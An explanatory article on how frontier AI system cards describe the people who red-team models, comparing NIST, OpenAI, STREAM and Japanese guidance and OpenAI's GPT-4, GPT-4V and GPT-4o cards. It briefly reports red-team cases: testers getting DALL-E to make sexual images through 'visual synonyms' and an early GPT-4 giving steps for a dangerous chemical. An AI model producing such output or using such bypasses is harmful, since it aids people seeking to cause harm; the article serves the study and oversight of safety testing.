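# What frontier AI system cards disclose about the people who red-team the models

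## What is a system card, and what can it say about a model's testers?

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's safety testing and safeguards, usually when it releases the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now publish system cards routinely. System cards grew out of model cards, which date from 2018 and each describe a single machine-learning model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on AI documentation, Meta later argued that a card about the model alone leaves too much out, because risk arises in the whole product, including the data and software around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two overlap in practice, since model cards often discuss the wider system and system cards often discuss the model. Some developers put the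 same material in a technical report, and "system card" is a convenient name for all three.

Part of a typical system card covers red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail, cause harm or reveal dangerous abilities so that the developer can find and fix the faults. The term comes from military war games. By the 1960s, American planners had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" as the United States, and computer security specialists later borrowed the name for staged break-ins.

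Anyone who relies on a system card has to judge how hard the testers tried to break the model and whether they were capable of it. Finding no serious problems is good news if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time, but it means little if they were unskilled and rushed. Official guidance on documenting testers exists, but a reader can learn a lot by asking six simple questions about them.

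### How people red-team a model

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign. The company starts with the risks it is worried about and picks testers with relevant expertise, such as security researchers for hacking and people who know a region's politics for election rumours. It then chooses which version of the model to give them. Testers can use an early version without safeguards to see the model's raw abilities, or a nearly finished one to check whether the safeguards work.

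The testers then receive access to the model, instructions and a format for their notes. They write requests, read the answers, change the wording and try again. For each problem, they typically record the exchange, the kind of harm and a severity rating. The developer then sorts the findings according to its own policies, decides what to fix, and turns some of the attacks into automatic tests for later models. For example, testers got OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to produce sexual images by using "visual synonyms", harmless things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

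The instructions given to red-teamers can affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming and found instructions ranging from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with a list of subcategories. They also launched 22,500 attacks on five models, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included definitions of it. The attackers were AI models, so the effect on human testers is an inference, although the researchers adapted their instructions from exercises with people.

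Reporting comes last, and the developer decides what to include. Ahmad and colleagues mention the versions tested, the dates, the topics, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples as things a developer might choose to disclose. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no common standard for reporting. Only three of the six had specific, publicly available examples of what had gone wrong.

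### Who the testers are

System cards often don't distinguish between four groups of people in different positions. Brundage and colleagues complain that the cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that developers sometimes don't name them.

The developer's own staff can start testing earliest and can work on material too sensitive to show outsiders, but they work for the company whose product they are testing. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and they add that outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to block one.

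Developers recruit individual outside experts by invitation or application. Many are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as biology or law. Others know how to attack AI models.

A private red-teaming organisation is a company or group that a developer engages to attack its models and safeguards. It supplies its own people, so a reader may know the organisation's name but nothing about who did the work.

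Third-party evaluators are outside institutions that run their own tests and report the results. Some are public, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and others are private, such as the research organisation METR. Unlike a hired red-teaming firm, they decide what to test and attach their own name to the findings. The distinction is one of role, so the same organisation could do hired work for one developer and act as a third-party evaluator of another.

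Crowdworkers are also testers, though they usually have no special knowledge. Developers or researchers hire them through online platforms for short paid tasks. Automated attackers are AI models or other programs that generate attacks in bulk. They are not testers, because a tester is a person, but 190 of the 228 works in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues are about them.

Red-teamers work in several kinds of organizations. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming work, included six people inside technology companies, five university researchers, two employees of independent red-teaming companies and two people on government projects. A developer could truthfully describe nine of those fifteen as "external experts."

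### External, expert and independent

An external tester is someone the developer does not employ, though the developer may pay them. Whether a tester is an expert depends on what they know. A tester is independent to the extent that their pay, their access, their choice of tests and their freedom to publish do not depend on pleasing the developer.

A tester can be external, expert or independent without being all three. A virologist on the developer's staff is an expert but not external, while a crowdworker is external but may have no relevant expertise. A freelance virologist who hopes for another contract next year is external and expert, but not very independent.

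External testers are not necessarily independent. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the benefits of external red teaming because outsiders reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. But they also warn that testers often have research or business interests of their own. The developer decides who gets early access to a model, which the paper warns can give testers an advantage over rivals.

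Money is the more obvious tie between testers and developers. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluators typically get to work when a frontier company opts in, or when it commissions and pays them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted testing "second-party" evaluation, between the developer's in-house testing and true third-party evaluation.

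Taking part in an evaluation also doesn't mean controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results themselves, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. The evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. A list of participants would not show who did what in the paper's opening example, a joint exercise by several governments in 2025. Researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks and shared authorship of the report, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

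### Six facts worth knowing

Six facts about testers, the tester fields, cover most of what a reader needs: number, expertise, affiliation, independence, recruitment and effort.

The simplest detail a system card can give about a model's testers is how many there were. Without a number, "experts" could mean two people or two hundred. But having many testers doesn't guarantee that they tested for a wide range of harms. In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, some testers with short time limits kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

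Expertise covers both knowledge of a subject and skill at attacking models. Readers who know the testers' expertise can work out which failures they would have recognised. For example, a biologist can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, while most other people can't. Background also affects how testers see the job. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming data, and found that their disciplines shaped whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. If a system card omits the testers' expertise, a clean result may mean that the model behaved well or that no tester could spot the problem.

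The affiliation field lists the testers' employers. If a system card names an employer, readers can look up its record and its ties to the developer, or write to it with questions. Without the name, they often can't tell which of the four groups did the testing.

To judge whether testers were independent, a reader needs to know who paid them, who controlled their access, who chose the tests, and who could stop publication. The reader can then also judge how much to infer from a tester's silence. If a system card omits this information, the testers may still have been independent, but the reader can't tell, even if the card calls them "external".

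Recruitment is how the developer found its testers, whether through an open call, a personal invitation or a contract with a firm. Knowing this gives the reader some idea of who never had the chance to take part. A developer that invites people it already knows may get excellent testers who share its blind spots, and a reader cannot rule this out without knowing how the testers were recruited.

Effort is the testers' combined time, best given in person-hours. Engagements in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and two of the exercises in the 2024 survey lasted six or seven months.

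Effort matters because a clean result is only as good as the search behind it, and there is some simple arithmetic for this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a run of tests without a single failure should move someone who is unsure which of two models they have. Say the worse model misbehaves once in 1,000 tries and the better one once in 2,000. The worse model would get through 520 tries without a failure almost as often as the better one:

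(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

So the odds that this is the worse model fall by less than a quarter. Rare dangers need far more searching than common ones. If the failure rates were instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same 520 tries without a failure would divide those odds by almost 14.

Skilled testing can substitute for a large number of attempts. If a testing campaign would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a single failed campaign lowers the odds of danger ninefold. Matching that would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure them. The calculation also assumes that attempts are roughly independent, which they are not if every tester favours the same trick. Person-hours are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the testers' expertise and number.

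### One sentence, marked and rewritten

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "External experts in biology tested the model." A three-step scale is enough to mark what it discloses about the testers. A field is *stated* if a reader can fill it in without guessing, *partly stated* if the wording narrows the answer but leaves an important part open, and *absent* if the sentence gives no information about it.

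| Field | What a reader learns | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More than one person | Absent |
| Expertise | Biology, with no branch, level or experience of attacking models | Partly stated |
| Affiliation | Not the developer's employees | Partly stated |
| Independence | Nothing | Absent |
| Recruitment | Nothing | Absent |
| Effort | Nothing | Absent |

Only the mark for the number of testers is debatable. The plural rules out a single tester, but that is too little to count as narrowing the answer. No field is marked "stated", even though the sentence sounds quite informative on a first reading.

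Here is the same invented exercise with every field filled in:

> Twelve biologists from outside the company tested the model: seven virologists and five microbiologists, all with doctorates. Four had attacked AI models before. Five work at the University of Northmere, four at the Calder Institute and three at Harrowgate Testing, a private red-teaming organisation. We chose the nine from Northmere and Calder from 140 replies to an open call and hired the other three through Harrowgate. We paid fixed fees that did not depend on the findings. We chose the topics and the testers chose their methods. We could withdraw access at any time, and the testers may publish only with our consent. Each spent 40 hours on the work.

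Now suppose the card continues, "They found no meaningful help towards a biological weapon." Only the longer version gives a reader evidence for judging that claim. Twelve people who could recognise dangerous virology each spent about a working week looking, which is a serious effort. Eight had never attacked a model before, so a refusal may have stopped them where a practised attacker would have found a way round. None of them can publish without permission, so the lack of public disagreement is weak evidence that they agreed with the developer's summary.

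Some of this is unflattering to the developer. Readers still have to take the developer's word for all of it, but they now have three institutions to contact, even though the passage names no individual testers.

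## What does guidance ask developers to document about testers?

Government institutes, university researchers and AI companies have published a good deal of advice on red teaming since 2024, nearly all of it voluntary. Most of it mentions the testers. These mentions can include any of three requests to developers: choose certain people, record who they were, or tell the public about them.

Guidance can advise developers on which testers to choose, what to record about them, and what to publish. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon might be advised to put a virologist on the team, to record that she was on it and how long she worked, or to print those facts in the system card. The developer can follow any one of these pieces of advice and ignore the other two. Records can stay in the company's files, so only publication directly helps an outside reader.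 Advice on choosing testers is common, but advice on publishing facts about them is rare.

### How things stood in 2024

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues describes disclosure before most of this advice appeared. They searched for reports and news stories about recent red-teaming exercises and chose six: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of an early language model called Gopher, Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. For each exercise, they asked how the organisers defined red teaming, what model they tested, which risks they had in mind, who the evaluators were, what resources the evaluators had, and what came of the findings. The sample is small, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only what the organisers had made public.

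Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for reporting, but the gaps followed a pattern. Organisers who used crowdworkers usually disclosed costs, such as the hourly rate, but those who used subject experts did not, even though the experts seem to have had more time and computing power. None of the six gave a complete cost, which Feffer and colleagues thought was fairly safe to publish compared with examples of harmful output.

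Academic researchers did not disclose much more. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks. They sorted the papers by type of risk and method of attack, but not by team composition or resources, because the papers mostly focused on other things. Only 20 of the 104 relied on manual testing by people.

The 2026 paper *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* sorts exercises with human testers by expertise and by size (under 100 people, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more). It lists nine works under domain experts and four under expert red-teamers, with one work in both groups. So outsiders can determine the number of testers and their expertise for at least some published research.

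Part of the problem in 2024 was that people disagreed about what counted as red teaming. The survey quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, on "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". The Forum was also a source for four of the six case studies, so outsiders trying to learn how companies tested their models were relying partly on the companies' own association.

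Feffer and colleagues responded with a question bank for people who plan and run red-teaming exercises. Its questions about the team cover:

- the criteria for including or excluding people, and the reasons for them
- how varied the members are demographically
- how many work for the developer and how many come from outside
- how subject knowledge is spread across the team
- which biases or blind spots the team might have
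- what encourages or discourages members from contributing

Other questions cover whether testers had a time limit and how much time, money, computing power and expert help the exercise used. Together, the questions touch on all six tester fields. They cover affiliation least thoroughly, because a count of insiders and outsiders doesn't show where the outsiders work.

The question bank doesn't specify who should see the answers. Organisers are asked who will have access to the reports and must justify withholding or delaying any details. A company could therefore answer every question carefully and keep the answers private, as long as it gave a reason. Feffer and colleagues do argue for some public disclosure, because readers need to know which harms the testers looked for to judge whether the results apply to their own use of a model. They also want reports to identify any significant risks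 that the team knowingly left untested.

### Advice on choosing testers

An early official text is the volume on generative AI, usually called AI 600-1, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, issued the final version of the volume in July 2024.

NIST writes that the quality of red-teaming results is "related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself". It recommends teams who know the subject and are aware of the social and cultural setting where people will use the system. It also favours a mix of disciplines and demographic groups, since people from different backgrounds can spot different flaws.

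NIST then describes four kinds of red-teaming exercise. In the first, members of the public use their own experience to attack a model, which tends to work better with large groups. In the second, the attackers are specialists in fields such as medicine or cybersecurity. The third combines the two groups when specialists are hard to recruit, for example by having experts check or rewrite prompts that members of the public wrote. In the fourth, people work alongside an AI system, which may cost less than using people alone.

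The difference matters because a thousand members of the public could all miss a subtle error in a drug dose that a few doctors would catch. Yet the passage contains only advice on assembling a team and using its findings, with no request that developers report which kind of exercise they ran.

In the same part of AI 600-1, NIST advises organisations that collect public feedback, including through red teaming, to follow the rules for research on human subjects, such as obtaining informed consent and compensating participants. This advice is meant to protect participants, but readers would also need information about pay to judge whether testers had a financial reason to please the developer.

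A Carnegie Mellon University white paper from the same period similarly listed the diversity of a red team's backgrounds and expertise as an important consideration, and called for the field to move towards standards.

There is less agreement on whether testers have to come from outside the company. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires it, defining red teaming in *AI Red Teaming* as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Under that definition, employees who attack their own company's model are not red-teaming. NIST's definition has no such condition and describes red teaming as often taking place in collaboration with developers. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, explicitly count a company's own dedicated testers as an internal red team. So when a system card says a model "underwent red teaming", readers can't tell whether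 the testers were independent unless they know which definition the developer used.

The people building the models seem to favour outside testing. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues cites a poll by Schuett and colleagues of people at laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence. In it, 98% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that such laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The statement did not cover describing those teams to the public.

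Japan's official guidance is the most procedural of the group. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists fifteen steps for a company, from deciding to set up a red team to following up after improvements. The institute released version 1.00 in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025, and plans to keep revising it. For the later version, the institute red-teamed an AI system that looks up documents before answering, and wrote up examples of the paperwork from the exercise.

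All three kinds of request have a counterpart in these steps, although the reporting is part of running the exercise. The red team has two roles, an attack planner or conductor and an expert on AI systems. The second step includes selecting and contracting a third party, which the guide defines as an evaluation organisation other than the company's own. Testers keep records during the attacks. Afterwards, the company prepares a report, has stakeholders review it and then reports the final results. The guide is a manual for commissioning and running red teaming, intended for managers and executives of businesses that develop or provide AI systems, and it does not explain how to interpret a finished system card.

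### Advice on keeping records

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, has the most detailed official wording on what to record about red-teamers, but NIST has published it only as a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote these voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models, for instance to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or produce sexual images of children.

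The latest version is the second public draft, from January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the public had until 15 March 2025 to comment. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, covered the first draft, and a March 2026 update to that article mentions the second draft but no final version. This suggests that the guidelines had been in draft for more than a year, though a news article is weak evidence of a government document's status.

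NIST recommends choosing testers for their ability to succeed at the task, based on factors including relevant expertise, diversity of perspectives, "their independence from the model developer" and a "lack of incentives that conflict with their red-teaming goal". These criteria are more demanding than those in AI 600-1's passage on red teaming, which covers expertise and diversity but not independence.

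The draft also recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic threat actor. For example, three biologists with a week each would fall short of a small group of trained biologists who could spend a year on a project. NIST suggests making up the difference by giving the testers extra resources or making their task easier, perhaps with deeper access to the model or by splitting a complicated task into parts. It also recommends removing legal obstacles, for example by waiving terms of service that would forbid the attacks.

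A developer can make this comparison only if it knows who its testers are and how long they have, so NIST suggests documenting "the composition and expertise of the red team" for every exercise. The same entry should cover the goal, the risks tested, the testers' resources and level of access, and the time they had. A separate entry summarises the results and includes the team's feedback on how to interpret them. This feedback is valuable because testers may disagree with the developer about whether a failed attack means the model is safe.

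Independence appears in the advice on choosing a team but not in the list of things to document. "Composition" could be read generously to include it, but a developer could satisfy the wording by writing "six outside specialists, 200 hours" without recording who paid the specialists or whether they wanted another contract. The developer could also describe the people on the team without explaining how it found them.

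NIST's draft recommends that developers share at least as much detail as its documentation lists contain, where appropriate, with other developers, companies that deploy the model and other businesses in the supply chain. For the public, it recommends regular transparency reports that give the methods and results of evaluations in as much detail as public safety allows. The list of contents for these reports has no item on testers. A developer might reasonably treat the make-up of a red team as part of the method and publish it, but another could share it only with businesses and still claim to have followed the draft.

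### Advice on telling the public

The OpenAI paper by Ahmad and colleagues, dated 21 November 2024, addresses public disclosure about red-teamers more directly than the NIST draft does, but it leaves disclosure optional. Developers "might choose to disclose" the scope, assumptions and criteria of their testing "in various ways", and the disclosure "may include" the "backgrounds and focus areas of those conducting the testing". This wording allows a developer to publish a paragraph on every tester or nothing at all.

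Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's practice, draw general lessons from it, and cite six system cards in which the company gave details of red teaming. It would be unfair to treat their paper as a failed standard, but readers can't use it to argue that a particular system card falls short.

The paper is much more specific about how to compose a team. Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal mix may vary by professional background, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken. It also depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misleading pictures and bias in images was more relevant. Outside testers might be individual experts, specialist firms, academic groups or members of the public competing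 for bounties.

A company that balances its team of testers by profession and language must already know those details about them. Publishing a summary would therefore take very little extra research, though the company might still have to protect the testers' privacy.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of explicit rules on publication, though it mainly covers another kind of test. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting how a developer tested a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Its authors, who come from several research organisations including METR, published version 1 in August 2025 with feedback from 23 outside experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest.

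STREAM focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues state that many of its requirements will also matter for red teaming, but that meeting them would not be enough. STREAM's most detailed rules about people cover the graders, who mark a model's written answers, and the human comparison group, whose members take the same test to show how the model compares with people.

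At minimum, developers must state graders' specific qualifications, such as a doctorate in microbiology, and any institutional affiliation. For full credit, they must also give the number of graders and briefly describe how the graders were recruited. For the comparison group, the minimum is the number of people and their qualifications. Full credit also requires an account of recruitment, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group.

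McCaslin and colleagues give a reason for each of these details. With only a few graders, one person's mistakes can distort the score. Recruitment can bring in people who resemble each other, and "expert" can mean almost anything unless the report specifies the field and level. The same reasoning applies to red-teamers, perhaps more strongly, because much of a red-teaming exercise depends on what the testers thought of trying, whereas a benchmark has a fixed list of questions that someone else could run again.

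In the sample answer about graders, a developer recruits five microbiologists with doctorates through the expert network of a fictional firm, DefCorp. The developer pays them, trains them for two hours and states that they have no ongoing conflicts of interest. Payment and conflicts of interest appear only in this example, not in the criterion itself, so a report could get full marks on that criterion without disclosing whether the graders depended on the developer for money.

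One STREAM criterion covers red-teamers. To earn full credit, a developer that tried to get round a model's safeguards during testing must briefly describe how rigorous the attempts were, and STREAM suggests time spent as the measure. Its sample text describes an internal red team that spent 240 person-hours over six weeks. However, the criterion doesn't require any description of the red-teamers themselves. A report could therefore satisfy STREAM while including more information about the people who graded the answers than about the people who attacked the model.

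The sentence "External experts in biology tested the model" shows how these documents differ. It mentions the testers' background and focus area, which is all that Ahmad and colleagues suggest disclosing about people. It would get no credit under STREAM's rule for graders, because it gives neither a specific qualification nor an institution. Under NIST's draft, the developer might have an excellent record of the exercise in its files, but readers couldn't tell from the sentence.

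Extending the grader rule to red-teamers would be fairly easy, and would mainly mean adding their experience of attacking AI models. The reporting may not take much work. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also allow reports to omit anything likely to identify individual graders. If other details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

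STREAM also requires the information to be in the model report itself, and a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a separate paper. This rule would be useful for system cards generally, because without it the number of testers might be public only in a document that few readers of the system card would open.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers published all three before STREAM existed, so the comparison describes earlier reporting and can't show whether the standard changed anything.

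In Europe, McCaslin and colleagues note, tests for dangerous capabilities are also a key component of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### The guidance against the six fields

Developers now have guidance on what to document about testers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to comprehensive red-teaming guidelines that aim to address some of the practice's weaknesses, and it lists team composition among the factors that can significantly affect results. But the official NIST text with the best wording on records is still a draft, and the strictest publication rules are voluntary and mainly concern graders and comparison groups.

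The table compares five texts that specifically address the people who test models. "Choose" means advice on selecting a team, "record" means a fact to establish or write down, and "publish" means a fact to include in the public report. "Implied" marks a broad term, such as "composition", that could cover the field without naming it. A dash means the relevant passage contains no request about that field.

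| Guidance | Status | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Independence | Recruitment | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues, question bank | Academic proposal, 2024 | Record | Record | Record, but only inside or outside | Record incentives | Record selection criteria | Record |
| NIST AI 600-1, passage on red teaming | Final, July 2024 | Choose large groups for public exercises | Choose | – | – | – | – |
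| Ahmad and colleagues, composition and disclosure | Company paper, November 2024 | – | Choose; may publish | – | – | – | – |
| NIST AI 800-1, practice on red teaming | Second draft, January 2025 | Implied | Choose; record | Implied | Choose | – | Choose; record |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Voluntary standard, version 1, August 2025 | Publish | Publish | Publish for graders | – | Publish | Publish for attempts to bypass safeguards |

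Expertise is the only field that all five texts explicitly ask developers to document. Developers also have the least reason to hide it, since naming leading virologists among the testers makes the testing sound better. The next most common fields are the time testers had or spent, which three texts cover, and the number of testers, which three request explicitly and a fourth implies.

The guidance asks for much less about the remaining fields. Only STREAM calls for the names of institutions, and only for graders and the people who wrote the answer keys. STREAM also covers recruitment, as does the question bank by Feffer and colleagues, in the form of selection criteria. NIST treats independence as a factor in choosing a team, and Feffer and colleagues ask about incentives, but none of the five texts explicitly asks developers to publish who paid their red-teamers or whether the red-teamers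 were free to disagree in public.

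## What have OpenAI's GPT system cards said about testers, from GPT-4 to GPT-6?

Almost none of this guidance existed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the company had to decide for itself what to publish about its testers. It published a good deal, some of it unflattering. Its later descriptions of them vary a lot, sometimes from one month to the next.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4V

OpenAI engaged "over 50 experts" to attack GPT-4 before release, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The main text lists four of their fields: long-term risks from misaligned AI, cybersecurity, biological risk and international security.

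The system card at the end of the report describes the testers more fully. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release. It approached researchers and industry professionals, mainly in fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose people for their earlier research or experience in the areas of risk. OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting group was biased toward people who were highly educated or experienced in industry, and who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

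That admission is useful because GPT-4 was a product for speakers of many languages. OpenAI had a standard exam translated into 26 languages, and GPT-4 beat the best earlier English-language results in 24 of them. A reader who knows where the testers came from can guess that they were better at catching a harmful answer in English than one in Swahili or Latvian. Without it, the reader would have only the number 50 and the list of fields, which make the team sound broader than it was.

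The report also gives an example of what an expert could contribute. One prompt described a new way to make a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients, and promised a plain-language explanation that anyone could follow. An early version of GPT-4 continued with the steps and a chemical scheme, which OpenAI removed from the printed example. The released version refused. OpenAI had used material from the experts to collect more training data on refusing such requests. Someone who didn't know chemistry could have written the prompt, but would have struggled to judge whether the answer was dangerous or nonsense.

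In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks its "expert adversarial testers and red teamers" and lists 41 people. If more than 50 experts took part, at least ten are missing from the list, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference there. Some testers, particularly those who worked on weapons or national security, may have preferred to stay anonymous, but that is a guess.

The acknowledgements list no employer for any of the 41 testers. The next paragraph thanks four people who ran the simulated bar exam and does give their affiliations, the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre, so OpenAI had no general objection to printing where outsiders worked. A reader can look up many of the testers, since some are well-known academics, but would have to do it one by one and could easily pick the wrong person for a common name.

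OpenAI describes its own staff much more precisely. The credits group employees by task, with categories as specific as "training run babysitting", and list OpenAI's internal adversarial testers separately. That list has 62 people on it, counting two repeated names once each. By the published names, more insiders than outsiders tested GPT-4 adversarially. Few developers have published enough to allow this comparison, but it is rough because the outside list is incomplete and an employee could be listed after one afternoon of testing.

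The GPT-4 system card names one outside institution, the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously and gather resources. The center's evaluation team later became METR. The card also lists experts' names and fields but doesn't match most of the names to fields, so readers can't tell who tested chemistry, who tested economics, or how many testers each field had.

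A sentence before the 41 names states that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. This protects the testers and warns readers, who could otherwise mistake a list of respected researchers in a product document for a list of people who supported the release. The sentence leaves open whether any testers objected to the release and what would have happened if they had.

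Six months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to interpret images, using a version of GPT-4 called GPT-4V. The *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (25 September 2023) says OpenAI studied the model's behaviour through experiments by its own staff and "external expert red-teaming".

The names are in a separate document, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which lists 25 outside testers, again without employers and under the same statement about endorsement. Three of the 25 were also on the GPT-4 list. The document also names the three people who led the red teaming for OpenAI. The credits don't indicate whether the 25 were the whole team, and the experience with GPT-4 is a reason not to assume they were.

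The GPT-4V card says that outside experts tested the model, but 25 of their names are in a separate file whose title suggests a list of employees. Readers could easily miss the names there, and STREAM would give no credit for listing them there.

At about this time, OpenAI also changed how it found testers. It had approached the GPT-4 testers itself, but now it announced an open call for domain experts to join a Red Teaming Network, with applications closing on 1 December 2023. OpenAI still chose among the applicants. However, an open call gives a chance to qualified people the company has never heard of, which might reduce the bias that OpenAI had admitted to in March.

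### GPT-4o

The testers for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, are the ones OpenAI has described in most detail. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, puts the team at "more than 100 external red teamers" who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Testing began in early March 2024 and ran to late June, in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
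|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images |
| 3 | 65 | Candidates for release with better safeguards, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in live voice conversations through the iPhone app |

These headcounts add up to 170, so if the team had only slightly more than 100 members, about 70 of the places went to people who had taken part in an earlier phase. Returning testers can check whether a safeguard fixed the problem they had found, and newcomers are more likely to try something different. Most of the effort came late, and only ten people saw the earliest versions, when OpenAI had the most time to make changes.

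The languages and countries look like a response to the bias in the GPT-4 team, and they are directly relevant to a model that takes in and produces speech. But the totals can mislead, because one tester who speaks a language is enough to add it to the 45, and one with a background in a country is enough to add it to the 29. A team of 72 Americans and one person from each of 28 other countries would fit the description. OpenAI could have given the number of testers from each region in one more line.

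A footnote lists 26 fields of expertise, including biology, law, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). OpenAI describes the fields as "self-reported", so readers shouldn't assume the company checked anyone's credentials. As with GPT-4, OpenAI doesn't say how many testers came from each field or how senior they were, so "biology" could mean a professor of virology or a recent graduate.

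OpenAI says it asked the testers to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards, with special attention to speech. In the first three phases, they used an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI therefore set the tasks and controlled access, which are two of the four things needed to judge the testers' independence. In this passage, OpenAI does not say who paid the testers or whether they could publish their own findings.

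The GPT-4o card also omits how OpenAI found the testers. The Red Teaming Network is a plausible source for many of them, since it had closed its applications three months before testing began. However, the card's account of the four phases doesn't mention the network. The GPT-4o card is therefore less informative about recruitment than the GPT-4 card, even though it has more numbers.

The card gives dates and headcounts but not hours, so readers can't tell whether the 65 people in phase 4 each spent a weekend or a month on it. Outside testers were still attacking the version of GPT-4o that software developers use when OpenAI published the card, so the final headcount may have been higher.

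At the end of the card, OpenAI names 97 red-teamers. If the team had just over 100 members, only a handful are unnamed, compared with at least ten of the GPT-4 testers. One person is listed by first name and an initial, which suggests that testers had some say in how OpenAI identified them. At least seven of those named were also credited for GPT-4V, so OpenAI used some testers more than once.

OpenAI still doesn't list the testers' employers. Under a separate heading, "Red Teaming Organizations", it lists METR, the security company Virtue AI, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. It is unclear whether people from these three organisations are among the 97. The heading also mixes different roles, because elsewhere in the card OpenAI treats outside assessments of dangerous abilities as third-party work, separate from the four phases of red teaming.

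For METR, an appendix at least gives examples of the tests. It describes four kinds of task, such as attacking a practice website or training a program to classify recordings of monkeys, and estimates how long an expert would need. The estimate for the monkey task is 945 minutes, or nearly 16 hours. These estimates measure how difficult the tasks were for a person, not how long METR spent testing GPT-4o, so they shouldn't be counted as testing effort.

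The GPT-4o system card links outside contributors to specific work more clearly for its African-language tests than for its red-teaming. OpenAI worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers on translated and newly written tests in five African languages. The card names ten people who contributed to this work and identifies three of them as the principal collaborators, so a reader with doubts about the Yoruba results would know whom to ask. It also names 97 red-teamers, but doesn't show which of them tested child safety.

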